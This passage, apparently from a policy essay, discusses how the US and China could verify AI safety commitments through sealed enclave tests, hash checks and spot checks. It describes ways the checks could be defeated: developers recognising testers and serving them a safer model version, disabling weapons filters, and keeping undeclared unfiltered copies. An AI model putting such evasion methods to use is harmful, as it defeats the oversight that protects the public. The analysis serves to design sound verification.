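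The two governments would also need hardware they both trusted. The protection fails if the cloud company and the chip maker work together against a user. In the pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud service and verified the signed hash, and the chips came from Intel and Nvidia. A Chinese tester would have had to trust three American companies. AVERI also accepted that some of Google's code was closed to inspection.

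Large models are another obstacle. The pilot used one AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model the size of Kimi K3, at about 2.8 terabytes, would need at least 35 such chips just to hold its parameters. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that enclaves on AI chips do not yet support work spread across several chips.

Testers can download an open-weight model, so they don't need an enclave to test it. American officials can therefore test many leading Chinese models without permission, while Chinese institutes cannot do the same with most of the best American ones. MacCarthy and Schonander write that Dario Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. According to the Asia Society, Chinese researchers consider such access necessary for assessing safety, but people in Washington can easily see the request as an attempt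 to get American technology. A sealed test would partly reduce that suspicion because the tester never receives the model.

### A biology test on a model that refuses political questions

Suppose a Chinese company sells access to a closed model that won't discuss Tiananmen, and an American institute wants to know whether the model helps people make pathogens. The two governments agree on a sealed test with 150 dangerous biology questions and 50 harmless ones. To pass, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the dangerous questions and answer at least 90 percent of the harmless ones. The harmless questions prevent a model from passing by refusing everything.

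The model refuses 146 of the dangerous questions, or 97 percent, and answers 47 of the harmless ones, or 94 percent. A grading program that both sides approved counts the results inside the enclave, and the American institute receives only the word "pass". It does not learn which dangerous questions the model answered or what the model says about Tiananmen. A model that discussed the protests freely could have produced the same result.

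Politics could still enter through the choice of questions. A question about how COVID-19 began may look like harmless biology, but a Chinese model might refuse it for political reasons. A tester could also deliberately put questions about Taiwan among the harmless ones. The model has already refused three questions in that set, so three more refusals would turn its pass into a fail. Baker and colleagues note that a tester can steal very little information through a pass-or-fail result, but a tester could learn more by repeating the test with different questions.

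Beijing could guard against this by reading the questions first, but then it could also give them to the developer. Letting Beijing read them afterwards would be safer. The American institute would hand over a hash of its list before the test and the list itself once it had retired the questions. It could not secretly remove a question about Taiwan, because any change to the list would change the hash. But the institute would have to keep writing new questions, and some of the dangerous ones might be too sensitive to give to a rival. The governments could ask specialists from a third country to read those.

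### How the deployed version could differ

A pass applies only to the version tested in the enclave. The company could retrain the model the next day to make it more helpful and weaken its refusals, even unintentionally. Scher and Thiergart note that developers often change models between outside testing and release. A checker could detect changes by comparing a hash of the tested parameters with one from the version in use. But even a harmless update changes the hash, so the agreement would have to specify which updates require a new test.

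The company could also switch off the weapons filter without changing the parameters, so the hash would have to cover the filter too. Companies in China are supposed to update their political keywords weekly, so if both kinds of filter were in one file, the hash would change every week. To avoid this, the company could keep the weapons filter in a separate file, run it on every request and leave the political filter out of the hash. The checker could then confirm that the weapons filter was unchanged without seeing any banned political terms.

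A hash cannot reveal a second copy of a model that the company has not declared, such as an unfiltered version for the army. To rule that out, the checker would have to know about every running copy. Scher and Thiergart consider this difficult and think the most promising approach is to keep the model's parameters in a few closely monitored places.

Spot checks on the public service are possible today. A tester would open ordinary accounts and ask similar biology questions. If the sealed version had refused 97 percent of dangerous questions and the public version refused only 80 of 100, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. A dishonest company might recognise testers by their questions or internet addresses and show them a safer version, as Baker and colleagues warn. In China, companies must report users who engage in illegal activity, so the agreement would have to protect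 testers from the police without telling the company which accounts were theirs.

Cloud companies do not yet routinely offer the proof a checker would want. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that Google and Amazon both provide enclaves, but not in their main services for running AI models. Customers of those services therefore cannot get proof from an enclave that a particular model produced a particular answer.

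### What is ready now

Ansari assessed 20 hardware methods and found that the ones most needed for treaties are the least developed. The table combines Ansari's ratings with estimates from Scher and Thiergart and from Baker and colleagues.

| Task | Available now | Still research |
|---|---|---|
| Count chips | Inspections, sales records and satellite images of large sites | Meters built into chips, which could take 18 months to 4 years to develop and 4 more to spread |
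| Recognise a large training run | Power and network readings, if the data centre cooperates | Readings that a company cannot fool by disguising its work |
| Test a closed model privately | Enclaves for small models | Enclaves that hold the largest models and can resist a government's attacks |
| Match the tested model to the one in use | Inspectors and spot checks | Secure comparison of hashes, 1 to 4 years away by a 2024 estimate |
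| Discover deliberate cheating | Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Technical checks that work against a determined government |

Whistleblowing requires no new technology, but whistleblowers need protection from their own governments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty offers them none. The paper suggests an additional agreement that would legally classify retaliation for AI whistleblowing as persecution, which could help whistleblowers claim asylum.

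The same draft would have the United States and China each run its own verification effort. It would also let a government request an inspection of a suspicious site, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. That convention allows the host to cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and restrict sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. An AI agreement could similarly let a host hide user logs and political filters while inspectors checked the chips or the weapons filter. Such inspections might be rare, however, since no government requested one in the convention's first 28 years.

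### Letting each country's own institute do the testing

Governments could start without foreign inspectors. An American and a Chinese institute would agree on something to measure, such as how much a model helps novices plan work with a pathogen. They would share the test's design and grading rules but keep the most dangerous questions to themselves. Both would then try the test on the same open-weight model. If one team scored the model 40 and the other 70, they would look for the reason before relying on the test. Once their scores were close, each would test its own country's closed models and report the results to the other.

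The expert meetings that MacCarthy and Schonander propose could host this exchange. Neither side would have to hand over user logs, hidden instructions or filter lists. The institutes should be careful about sharing techniques for getting a model's best performance, since these could help the other country improve its own models.

This arrangement cannot catch a government that lies. Matching scores on an open-weight model show that both institutes can run the test, but not that either reports honestly on models the other cannot see. The arrangement therefore suits precautions that each country wants for its own sake.

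### Whether both countries have a body that can do it

The American testing centre, CAISI, has the technical skill. According to the Asia Society, it has voluntary arrangements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI, but no mandatory ones. Its leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026, the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. A Chinese institute working with CAISI might have to start again with new people after each change of leadership.

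The China AI Safety and Development Association does not test models itself, but some of its members do. Shanghai AI Laboratory is probably the best candidate among them because of its biology and chemistry tests. Cooperation with another member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, would be awkward because it has been on an American trade blacklist since 2025. The Asia Society finds no sign that Chinese institutes have the close ties to biosecurity specialists and the police that secret testing would require. It adds that American officials, including CAISI's, have not seriously engaged with China's AI safety researchers.

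Even a technical meeting can go off topic if the wrong people attend. MacCarthy and Schonander say the 2024 Geneva talks drifted into politics and trade because the delegations were mismatched, and they recommend sending specialists together with suitably senior officials.

Neither CAISI nor Shanghai AI Laboratory can yet make a developer take part in testing. The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet censor, could require Chinese companies to submit their models to the laboratory, but it should not choose the questions or see the answers, and should receive only a pass or fail for each model. Congress could let CAISI require American developers to take part, but only in tests for the three dangers.
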